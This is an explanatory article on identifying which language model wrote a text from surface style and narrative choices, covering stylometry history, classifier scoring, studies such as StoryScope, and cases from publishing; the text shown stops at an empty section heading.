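# Identifying which language model wrote a text from its style and storytelling, and explaining the result with SHAP

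## The task of naming the model behind a text

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text from the text itself. The possible authors now include large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of writing to produce new text. *Attribution* of machine text means choosing, from a list of candidates, the model or company's line of models that produced a passage. Researchers measure features of the passage, such as how often a grammatical form occurs or how a story ends, and pass the measurements to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which measurements go with which author. A method called SHAP then gives each feature a share of the classifier's answer to show which habits of writing led to it.

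A *model family* is the series of models that one developer releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A *model version* is one release within a family, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5.4. The task may be to identify either, and a method that identifies families well may still identify versions poorly.

### Attribution, detection and watermarking

*Detection* is the narrower task of deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, rank four problems from simplest to most complex: naming a human author, detecting machine text, naming the model behind a machine text, and sorting out texts that a person and a model wrote together. They note that most earlier work on machine text stopped at detection. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*,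 treat naming the model as a special case called "model sourcing".

*Watermarking* can also tie a text to a particular model. As the model writes, the developer's software slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word in a hidden pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can later test a text for it. Yang and colleagues point out that this typically requires full access to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A publisher with a suspicious manuscript has no such access, and no one can add a watermark to a text after it is written. Attribution from style needs no help from the developer, but its evidence is statistical, and a different author may share the same stylistic habits.

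### Who wants to know

Publishers have the most visible need. In March 2026 Hachette Book Group withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had self-published in February 2025. Hachette cancelled the American edition due that spring and discontinued the British edition, which had come out in November 2025 and sold 1,800 print copies. According to The Washington Times (2026), the publisher acted a day after The New York Times presented it with evidence of AI use. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that a test by Max Spero, the founder of the detection company Pangram, attributed 78% of the text to AI. Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the book used it without her knowledge.

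All of this is evidence about detection. A figure of 78% does not identify the model or show whether the author or the editor used one. Attribution might have given Hachette something to check against the editor's records, though it could not have shown who typed the prompts. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, warned in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) that such accusations are "incredibly difficult to prove" and will also fall on authors who did not use AI. In November 2026 an agent dropped another novelist after a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram. The novelist offered eleven drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that such documents prove little because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision.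 The novelist denies the allegation in a statement covered in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026).

Forensic analysts have long used authorship attribution. Huang and colleagues list murders disguised as suicides, terrorist threats and fake reviews among the cases where it mattered who wrote a text. Model developers also have a commercial interest in attribution. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs would want to look for its model's habits in the rival model's text. That training would also reduce the differences between the models that attribution depends on.

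### From the Federalist Papers to machine text

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, was developed on texts by human authors. Its standard example is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published under the name Publius to urge Americans to ratify the Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace made the first rigorous statistical attempt to settle the matter, according to *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025). Sentence length could not distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59, according to Time's *Madison's Avenue*. Mosteller and Wallace instead counted small words such as *upon*, *by* and *to*, because a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject, while the rate of a word like *war* varies with the topic. They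 compared the rates in the disputed essays with those in each man's known essays and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

In 2002 Burrows turned the same idea into a general recipe, Burrows's Delta, whose steps *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) sets out. The analyst takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts, usually between 50 and 500 of them. For each word, the analyst subtracts the collection's average rate from the text's own rate and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies from text to text. The result is a z-score:

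z(word, text) = (rate in text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

Delta is the average absolute difference between the disputed text's z-scores and the candidate's across all the chosen words. If the disputed text uses *upon* at two standard deviations above average and the candidate at half a standard deviation above, that word contributes 1.5. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), Koppel, Schler and Argamon judged in a 2009 survey that the basic problem, with a fixed list of candidates and plenty of text from each, was broadly solved. They identified three harder cases: authors missing from the list, a change of genre, and very short texts.

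Language models have added new candidate authors to this old problem. Huang and colleagues describe a parallel move from hand-picked features to neural networks that turn a text into a long list of numbers. The networks tend to identify authors more accurately, but it is hard to tell what any one number stands for. Researchers who want to explain their results therefore still have reason to count features they can name.

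### Training, testing and scoring a classifier

Most attribution studies use a *closed-set classifier*, which must pick one of the candidates it was trained on. It will therefore give a wrong but confident-looking answer for a text from any other model. Researchers divide the texts into a *training set*, from which the classifier learns, and a *test set*, which is held back until the end. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 short stories by human authors, reconstructed a writing prompt from each, and had five models write to the same prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They trained on the stories from 8,739 prompts and tested on the stories from 1,377 others. They kept all six stories from each prompt in the same set so that the test would not repeat premises from the training data.

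Even a careful test measures accuracy only on texts like those in its collection. *Distribution shift* is a difference, such as in genre, prompt or model version, between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, trained classifiers to separate human text from the text of one model at a time. Accuracy was typically 93% to 98%, even when the training texts came from one broad collection of English and the test texts from another. On the abstracts of scientific papers, with machine versions from the older GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped significantly, and classifiers trained on text from untuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 scored 50%, no better than chance. Genre and model both changed in that test, so it cannot show which caused the drop.

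To score a classifier, researchers start with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts the test texts by true source and by the classifier's answer. Suppose a test set holds 100 texts from Claude, 100 from GPT and 50 from Gemini, and the classifier answers as follows.

| True source | Answer: Claude | Answer: GPT | Answer: Gemini | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 90% |
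| GPT | 16 | 80 | 4 | 100 | 80% |
| Gemini | 14 | 12 | 24 | 50 | 48% |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 30 | 250 | |
| Precision | 75% | 80% | 80% | | |

*Recall* is the share of a source's texts that the classifier identifies correctly. It identified 90 of Claude's 100 texts, a recall of 0.90. *Precision* is the share of the texts it attributes to a source that are really from that source. It attributed 120 texts to Claude and was right about 90, a precision of 0.75. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is closer to the lower of the two. For Claude it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65, or 0.82. For GPT it is 0.80 and for Gemini 0.60. *Macro-F1* is the average of the three F1 scores, 0.74. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 194 out of 250, or 0.78. It is higher because Gemini, the source that the classifier handles worst, has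 the fewest texts, whereas macro-F1 gives every source equal weight.

Precision matters most to someone judging a single suspect manuscript, and it depends on the mix of texts. If the test set held 100 Gemini texts instead of 50, and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would attribute 134 texts to Claude, and only 67% of those attributions would be right.

Using only storytelling choices, not style, Russell and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% at detection (telling human stories from AI stories) but 68.4% at attribution (naming which of the six sources wrote a story). Random guessing among six equally common sources would score about 17%, so 68.4% is well above chance but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

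Reinhart and colleagues trained one classifier on seven sources: human writers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and four variants of Llama 3. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes came from confusing two sizes of the same kind of model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. It mislabeled only 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-written.

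### Why models have recognisable styles

A language model learns from millions of writers but can still have a recognizable style of its own. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models tried to mimic particular people's reviews, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map. Such maps can exaggerate the separation between groups, so this is weaker evidence than a test score, but the classifier results show the same pattern.

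Language models can write differently because companies train them differently. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text and produces a *base model*. Two more stages usually follow, and *Large Language Models* (2026) defines both. *Instruction tuning* trains the model on instructions paired with example answers to teach it how to respond to requests. *Preference training* also uses information about which of several answers people prefer. Each company chooses its own texts, example answers and judges, and any of these choices can affect the model's prose.

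Reinhart and colleagues could compare Llama 3 directly before and after instruction tuning, because Meta publishes both versions. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the human had written next. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 source texts remained, from academic prose to television scripts. The base models used grammatical forms at rates close to the human ones, but the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at two to five times the human rate and favoured abstract nouns such as *development*. GPT-4o used the word *tapestry* in 23% of its texts. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. A simple classifier distinguished most of the models from humans with accuracy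 above 90%, but its accuracy was only about 75% on the Llama base models.

This is good evidence that tuning, more than the choice of pretraining text, pushes a model away from ordinary human style, but it comes from only one model family. OpenAI has not published an untuned GPT-4o. Reinhart and colleagues also could not say which part of tuning was responsible, because companies keep their methods private.

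In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through instruction tuning and preference training, and found that their short stories became more predictable. They also tested a suspected feedback loop, in which models that grade other models' writing reward predictable prose. When the tuned models acted as judges, their preference for predictable prose barely increased, so the loop does not look like the cause, at least in these two families.

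Studies disagree about how much tuning explains the stylistic differences between models and human writers. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that thirteen models departed from a reference level on an average of 19.9 out of 24 stylistic features, and that instruction-tuned and frontier models were no closer to it than the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the near-human style of the Llama base models. Part of the disagreement may come from the paper's cut-off, which counted any departure of more than 10%, so a small excess counted as much as a fivefold one.

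How well em dashes distinguish model text from human text depends on which models and human texts are compared. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found that models use them at 18.4% of the reference rate, contrary to the popular belief that models overuse them. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, 9.09 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for two Llama models. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

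Freeburg argues that models pick up a habit of marking boundaries with dashes from Markdown, the plain-text formatting code common on technical websites, and that later tuning strengthens or removes it. The evidence for the Markdown origin is thin. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, the tuned version produced none, and Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test because either a high or a low rate would fit it. The evidence for the effect of tuning is stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses the em dash, and companies whose models probably learned from similar web text ended up with very different rates.

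Linguists call one person's way of using a language an idiolect. An article in Scientific American applies the word to models and adds that their idiolects might change with each update. In Freeburg's counts, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model in March 2026, used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate. A classifier that had learned to recognise the GPT family by its dashes would therefore have lost that cue within a few releases.

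## Measuring surface style: words, grammar and punctuation

A *surface-style feature* is a measurement of wording, grammar, punctuation or sentence form, such as the rate of em dashes. Some researchers design a few hundred of these by hand. Others have a program count every short run of words and grammatical forms and keep a few thousand of the counts.

### Counting words and grammatical forms

The simplest feature is the rate of a single word, which is its count divided by the number of words in the text. The rates of small grammatical words, which separated Madison from Hamilton, also differ among language models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used *the*, *and*, *to* and *of* much less often than four other models on the same prompts.

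An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive items, so *according to* is a word 2-gram. Because nearly every text contains the commonest phrases, researchers often weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight(phrase, text) = rate in text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the phrase)

A phrase that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. Using weights of this kind, Sun and colleagues found that *certainly*, *such as* and *overall* pointed to ChatGPT, while *according to* and *based on* pointed to Claude. These phrases suit answers to a user's question but are rarely needed in a chapter of a novel. Word n-grams also reflect a text's topic, not only its style.

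Character n-grams are runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The 4-gram *ing,* records a word ending and the comma after it. Part-of-speech n-grams replace each word with its grammatical class, so that *the old man watched* becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and most of the topic disappears. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses such sequences, three to five items long, to find the habits of individual models:

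distinctiveness = ln[(share in this model's text + ε) ÷ (average share in the other models' text + ε)]

Here ε is 0.00001 and prevents division by zero. A sequence that makes up 0.4% of one model's sequences and 0.1% of the others' scores about 1.4. In a comparison of nineteen models, one of the top sequences for Qwen-3-8B was a verb, a pronoun and a verb forming a whole sentence, as in "Let me think."

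A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, can also link each word to the word it depends on, as *old* depends on *man* in *the old man*. Researchers count these dependency links or measure how deeply they nest.

### Sentence length, vocabulary and readability

Average sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's, and it distinguishes models poorly too. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia with six models and found that all the averages fell between 22.0 and 24.8 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per sentence. The standard deviation from text to text was more useful. It was 5.5 tokens for Wikipedia and 2.6 for GPT-4, so a text with unusually long or short sentences was more likely to come from Wikipedia than from GPT-4.

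The *type-token ratio* measures variety of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

The invented passage "The rain stopped and the street went quiet. The old man watched, and the rain returned." has 16 words, 11 of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.69. The first sentence alone has 7 different words out of 8, a ratio of 0.88. The second sentence adds only four new words because it repeats *the*, *rain* and *and*. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio tends to fall with length. Repeating the passage once would halve the ratio to 0.34 without changing the style.

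*Word entropy* measures how evenly a text spreads its uses over its vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over the different words, and p(w) is each word's share of the text. In the passage *the* has a share of 4/16 and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. *Rain* and *and* have shares of 2/16 and contribute 0.375 bits each. The eight words that occur once contribute 0.25 bits each. The total is 3.25 bits, against a maximum of 4 if all 16 words were different. The first sentence alone has an entropy of 2.75 bits, so entropy rises with length while the type-token ratio falls. A model that writes longer answers will differ on both measures even if its style is the same, unless the researcher first cuts all texts to one length.

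*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) adds a repetition ratio, the share of a text's n-grams that are repeats. In the passage, *the rain* and *and the* each occur twice.

Readability scores estimate how hard a text is to read. The Flesch Reading Ease score is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), and higher scores mean easier text. The passage has 8 words per sentence and 1.125 syllables per word, so it scores 103.5, which is very easy. A classifier that already uses sentence length and word length gains little from the score, since the formula only combines them. A text with long sentences and short words can also score the same as one with short sentences and long words.

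### Naming seven sources from ten sentences

Przystalski and colleagues tested hand-designed features and automatic counts on the same corpus. The human texts were the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles, many from a 2022 snapshot that predates ChatGPT. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Orca and Falcon) described the same subjects, given only their names. The main prompt asked for ten sentences of plain text.

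The first feature set came from StyloMetrix, an open-source program that computes 196 measures, including verb tenses, pronoun types and the type-token ratio. The second contained 3,000 frequencies of words in their dictionary form, parts of speech, dependency pairs and grammatical endings. It excluded names because they would have revealed the subject.

For the main tests they used boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. They split the subjects into ten parts, keeping all texts on one subject together, then trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. Boosted trees told Llama 2 from Orca 77% of the time, compared with 57% for a single decision tree and 50% for guessing.

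They scored the seven-way test with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. If all K sources are equally common and the classifier gives each answer about equally often, the coefficient reduces to

MCC = (accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

StyloMetrix features scored 0.72 and the frequency features 0.87. With seven sources these correspond to accuracies of about 76% and 89%.

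| True source | Average length (tokens) | Recall, StyloMetrix | Most common error | Recall, frequencies | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 243 | 90% | GPT-4 (4%) | 98% | GPT-4 (1%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 223 | 78% | Llama 3 (9%) | 83% | GPT-4 (8%) |
| GPT-4 | 218 | 73% | GPT-3.5 (11%) | 85% | GPT-3.5 (7%) |
| Llama 3 | 249 | 74% | GPT-4 (11%) | 85% | GPT-3.5 (7%) |
| Llama 2 | 152 | 72% | Orca (19%) | 96% | Falcon (3%) |
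| Orca | 144 | 67% | Llama 2 (22%) | 88% | Falcon (10%) |
| Falcon | 152 | 79% | Orca (9%) | 87% | Orca (11%) |

The classifier confused models within two groups, one containing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 and the other containing Llama 2, Orca and Falcon. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are in different groups even though they come from the same company. Llama 2, Orca and Falcon usually stopped after about seven sentences instead of ten, so some of the separation between the groups may reflect how well each model followed the length instruction.

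Llama 2's recall may have jumped from 72% to 96% because its texts contained redundant spaces, which have little to do with style. The frequency set left out punctuation, which carried traces of the clean-up of the Wikipedia text, but in the seven-way test it kept a marker for these spaces, which an editor or a word processor would remove.

Further checks with the frequency features tested only detection. In the first, the classifier was trained on Wikipedia and five of the models, then tested on the sixth, with each model left out in turn. It flagged more than 99% of the texts from four of the six models, but only 94% of those from Llama 3 and 88% of those from GPT-4, the strongest model in the set. In the second, two paraphrasing programs rewrote the machine texts, and the classifier flagged at least 98.8% of every batch. This check did not test whether paraphrased GPT-4 text could still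 be identified as GPT-4's, so the result has no direct bearing on attribution.

The third check used an outside benchmark, AuTexTification, in which classifiers are trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested on reviews and news. Macro-F1 was 0.54 for the frequency features and 0.48 for StyloMetrix, both close to chance. A simple baseline scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81. Przystalski and colleagues accept that their results apply to encyclopaedia-style text and that transfer to other kinds of writing is debatable. SHAP analysis of the same classifiers supports that caution, since several top features, such as dates and proper nouns, are typical of an encyclopaedia.

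### Habits that models in a family share

Llama 2 and Llama 3 ended up in different groups, so it is unclear how far models in the same family share a style. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees on word, character and part-of-speech n-grams from five public collections of human and machine text. In two tests, each comparing human writers and two models, the average F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.91.

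They also compared how well each kind of n-gram detected text from GPT-J, an older open model, across ten kinds of writing. Character n-grams alone reached an F1 score of 0.96, part-of-speech n-grams 0.88 and word n-grams 0.77. All three together scored 0.95, no better than characters alone. Word n-grams may have scored lowest because they depend on topic.

Seven separate trials tested how well a detector trained on human text and one model's text recognized text from other models. When the new text came from the same model family but a genre absent from the training set, the detector's recall of machine text fell by 0.01 on average. When it came from a different family but a familiar genre, recall fell by 0.62. But a change of subject area did lower performance on HC3, a collection of ChatGPT answers. The classifier's average F1 score there fell from 0.985 to 0.818 on subject areas, such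 as finance or medicine, that it had not trained on.

Some model families were more uniform than others. McGovern and colleagues measured how far each model's mix of parts of speech differed from the human mix, on a scale where 0 means identical. Three sizes of Llama scored 0.056, 0.055 and 0.053, while Meta's older OPT models ranged from 0.048 to 0.162. OpenAI's models moved further from the human mix with each release, from 0.032 for davinci-002 to 0.049 for davinci-003 and 0.056 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the other families consisted of different sizes of one model, so the 0.01 figure is mainly evidence about size and only weak evidence about successive versions.

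Models in the same family also write alike, which makes it hard to identify the specific model. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter sizes alone, accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

McGovern and colleagues suggested that the training data produce these habits, and an experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this. When they tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. However, data cannot be the whole cause. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still distinguish their text. Differences in model size, training settings and even the random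 starting point were enough to make the text distinguishable.

### Which parts of a text identify the model

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the text to see which ones a classifier needs. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. The main classifier was a fine-tuned *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

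| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The opening of each answer, up to 512 tokens | 97.1% |
| The words without punctuation, formatting or extra spaces | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs, with a simple linear classifier | 85.5% |
| Formatting marks only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

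Removing punctuation and formatting lowered accuracy by only two points. Shuffling the words lowered it by another six, which is roughly what word order contributed. Most of the information lay in which words a model used and how often, which explains why a simple count of words and word pairs scored within twelve points of the neural network. Shuffling the letters eliminated most of the accuracy, because it destroyed the words and the models use letters at almost the same rates.

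Formatting alone identifies a chatbot fairly well, with 73.1% accuracy. GPT-4o put key points in bold and added headings, while Claude usually wrote plain lists. The cues overlap, so a classifier can use one when another is missing. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to write in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. On base models, formatting alone gave 38.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The layout habits therefore come mostly from tuning, and they would help little with a novel, which has hardly any headings or bullet points.

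Models seem to differ in content as well as wording. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. The figure was 91.8% for Chinese translations and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. These results don't show how well paraphrasing would hide the source from an ordinary classifier, because this one was trained on paraphrased text.

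Newer systems are about as easy to tell apart. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, collected answers to shopping and company-reputation questions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok and Perplexity. A classifier using character n-grams was right 97.84% of the time, and one using only 24 formatting measurements was right 95.79% of the time. Before measuring these accuracies, Żatuchin cut every answer to its first 800 characters, because a limit on answer length had cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers to one group of questions in mid-sentence, against 2.2% of GPT-5.2's. A classifier could otherwise have recognised Gemini by its broken endings. On a separate set of questions with web search switched on, the classifier attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok.

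### Adding style features to a neural network

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, built a system called SSLA that gives a classifier both kinds of evidence. One path takes 140 style numbers:

- six measures of sentence length, type-token ratio, the shares of nouns and verbs, and the depth and length of dependency links
- 128 weighted counts of dependency patterns
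- six scores from a rewriting test, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the text and the scores measure how much it changed, on the theory that a human text changes more

The other path is RoBERTa, a neural network that encodes the whole text. A final layer learns how much to trust each path.

Lu and colleagues tested SSLA on text from humans and six models in three collections. Its macro-F1 scores were 0.945 on essays, 0.966 on Reuters news and 0.956 on a collection labelled WP. They call WP "Wikipedia Pages" and argue that style helps most there because factual prose is so uniform. But the data come from *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which describes WP as stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction. The 0.956 is therefore a result on fiction, and the explanation about factual prose does not apply. The six models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Dolly and StableLM,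 date from 2023.

The style features improved the results modestly. On the stories, RoBERTa alone scored 0.943, the style features alone 0.850 and the full system 0.956. Averaged over the three collections, the same three scores were 0.935, 0.892 and 0.956, with most of the improvement coming from the essays. Adding only the dependency patterns to RoBERTa gave 0.953, so the other twelve style numbers added almost nothing in that comparison.

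The system had a clearer advantage when data were scarce or unfamiliar. With 839 training texts, it reached about 90% accuracy, roughly 13 points above a neural classifier without style features. When trained on news and tested on essays, the system scored 0.708 and the classifier 0.466, though the system's score was far below the 0.966 it reached on news.

Lu and colleagues also give two examples in which the paths disagreed. In one, ChatGLM had written a fairy tale. The style path attributed it to ChatGPT, and RoBERTa corrected the error. In the other, a person had written a dark piece of Pokémon fan fiction. The style path correctly identified the author as human, but RoBERTa attributed the text to StableLM, and the combined system gave RoBERTa's answer.

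## Measuring narrative choices in stories

Surface style is easy to measure but also easy to change. The GPT family largely dropped its em dashes within a few releases, and an editor can find and delete any that remain with a search command. A *narrative feature* measures a storytelling choice, such as the order of events, the kind of ending or the way a story shows emotion. An editor usually has to rewrite scenes to change one. *StoryScope*'s first author, Jenna Russell, told 404 Media that the team hoped to move past text detection and "separate human ideas from AI-generated ideas". Russell is an intern at the detection company Pangram, which gave the project credits for running models.

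The argument for narrative features is that they are durable and help explain the result. They are less accurate on unedited stories, where classifiers that count words identify the source almost perfectly, while classifiers using StoryScope's narrative features often confuse one model with another.

### The parts of a story

StoryScope takes its categories from the taxonomy in *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), which was built to find gaps in existing tests of how well language models understand stories. The taxonomy sorts fifty aspects of narrative into twelve features and four dimensions. Three dimensions come from the narrative theorist Gérard Genette. *Story* is what happened, *discourse* is how the telling arranges it, and *narration* is who speaks and from what point of view. A mystery that opens at the funeral and works back to the murder can have the same story as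 one that opens with the murder, but its discourse is different. The fourth dimension, *situatedness*, comes from David Herman and covers the social context of the telling, including genre and the author's purpose.

StoryScope adapts the twelve features into ten dimensions and measures each with a set of questions about a story. Payam (2026) gives the number of questions per dimension in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, an independent reanalysis of the StoryScope data.

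| NarraBench dimension | StoryScope dimension | Questions | Example of what they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Agents | 54 | How the story conveys characters' emotions |
| Story | Social networks | 39 | Whether key scenes involve pairs or groups |
| Story | Plot | 28 | Whether subplots echo the main theme |
| Story | Setting | 27 | How many places the story visits |
| Story | Events | 26 | How continuous the chain of causes is |
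| Discourse | Revelation | 25 | How much information the reader has to wait for |
| Discourse | Temporal structure | 24 | How often the story jumps in time |
| Narration | Style | 39 | Diction, sentence rhythm, figurative language |
| Narration | Perspective | 17 | First, second or third person |
| Situatedness | Situatedness | 25 | Whether the narrator addresses the reader |

### Six versions of each story

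The human stories come from Books3, a collection of published books that raises copyright problems, as Russell and colleagues acknowledge. A language model read each story and wrote a prompt of at most 120 words that could have led to it. The prompt had to name a character or setting, convey the theme and mood, and leave the writer some freedom. In one example, the bioarchaeologist Temperance Brennan helps the Charlotte police with two cases of burned remains, and the work changes how she sees the living and the dead. The requested length was about 18,000 words.

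The Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi models each wrote a story from every prompt, except for a few gaps in the Claude and Gemini sets. This cost about $2,800 in total. With the human originals, the collection holds 61,608 stories.

Shared prompts keep the subject constant, so a classifier cannot recognise a model by the topics it usually writes about. But the human authors never saw the prompts, which summarise their finished stories, including the themes. A model that explicitly states the theme of the Brennan story may only be following instructions, so part of the difference between human and AI stories may come from the prompts. This does not affect comparisons among the five models, which all received the same prompts.

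The prompts also fix much of the narrative. Payam measured how far apart two models' stories were on 213 of the narrative questions and compared two distances: between stories from the same prompt, and between stories from different prompts on similar subjects. The result is an index of convergence:

convergence = (distance with similar prompts − distance with the same prompt) ÷ distance with similar prompts

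The average was 0.41, meaning that stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer. For the 690 prompts with a very close match elsewhere in the collection, the average was 0.25. A substantial part of what the questions measure therefore comes from the prompt rather than the model.

Some narrative scores may partly reflect story length, because a 3,000-word story has less room for subplots, places and minor characters. The human stories averaged 6,403 words, Claude's 6,817 and GPT's 6,651, but Kimi's averaged 3,274, Gemini's 3,155 and DeepSeek's 2,946. Russell and colleagues found that length did not explain the difference between human and AI stories, but they did not check whether it explained differences between models.

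### From templates to 304 questions

Russell and colleagues derived the questions by comparing outlines of the stories, called templates, instead of writing the questions by hand. A model converted each story into a template with fields for the main characters and how their emotions change, the events in order, the causal links between them, the central conflict, the flashbacks and the point of view. This removes most of the story's wording. In an early trial, the team compared the raw stories, which led to questions about humour, vocabulary and imagery. Templates led to questions about emotional arcs, relationships and flashbacks. Only 6 of the 20 most discriminating features were the same with and without templates.

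GPT-5.1 then compared the six templates for each of 100 development prompts and proposed questions that might separate the sources, 408 in total. The templates carried no author names, and the team randomised their order in pairwise comparisons. The team also tried Gemini 3 Flash, but it proposed far fewer questions.

Many candidate questions overlapped, such as one about "metanarrative self-awareness" and another about "self-reflexive narration". To merge them, the team used an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Any pair above 0.85 joined the same cluster, so if question A matched B and B matched C, all three joined even if A and C were less alike. The team kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster, which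 removed 104 duplicates and left 304 questions. A cut-off of 0.90 would have left 372, many of them obvious duplicates.

Three of the final questions, with their possible answers, are:

- **Secondary character density (agents):** How many minor characters are there? The choices are 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, and 8 or more.
- **Fourth-wall breaking (situatedness):** Does the narrator speak directly to the reader? The answer is yes or no.
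- **Global narrative schema (events):** Which large patterns are central to the story? The scorer can choose several from a list of eight, including a quest, a mystery, an ordeal, a heist and a slice of life.

The questions came from comparing these six sources, so they cover the ways these six differ. Another model might have a distinctive habit that none of the 304 questions covers.

### Separating narrative from style

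Russell and colleagues count a question as style if it can be answered only from the texture of the prose, and as narrative if it mainly concerns content or structure. They had GPT-5.4 rate how much each of the 304 questions depended on style, then excluded 47, leaving 257 for the narrative classifier. The style dimension contains only 39 questions, so at least eight of the excluded questions came from other dimensions.

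Some of the questions they kept are hard to separate from style. One concerns the density of sensory description, which Russell and colleagues recognise as a borderline case but count as narrative. An editor could lower the score by cutting adjectives and images without changing the plot. Another concerns how a story conveys emotion. Changing one sentence from "her chest tightened" to "she was afraid" replaces a bodily image with an explicit label. NarraBench also places allusion under style, whereas StoryScope places several questions about references to other books under situatedness and counts them as narrative.

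All three questions are among the 30 core features that best separate human from AI stories, so the claim that narrative works without style depends partly on where the line between narrative and style is drawn. GPT-5.4, which rated the questions, was also one of the models that the classifier had to identify.

### Scoring the stories

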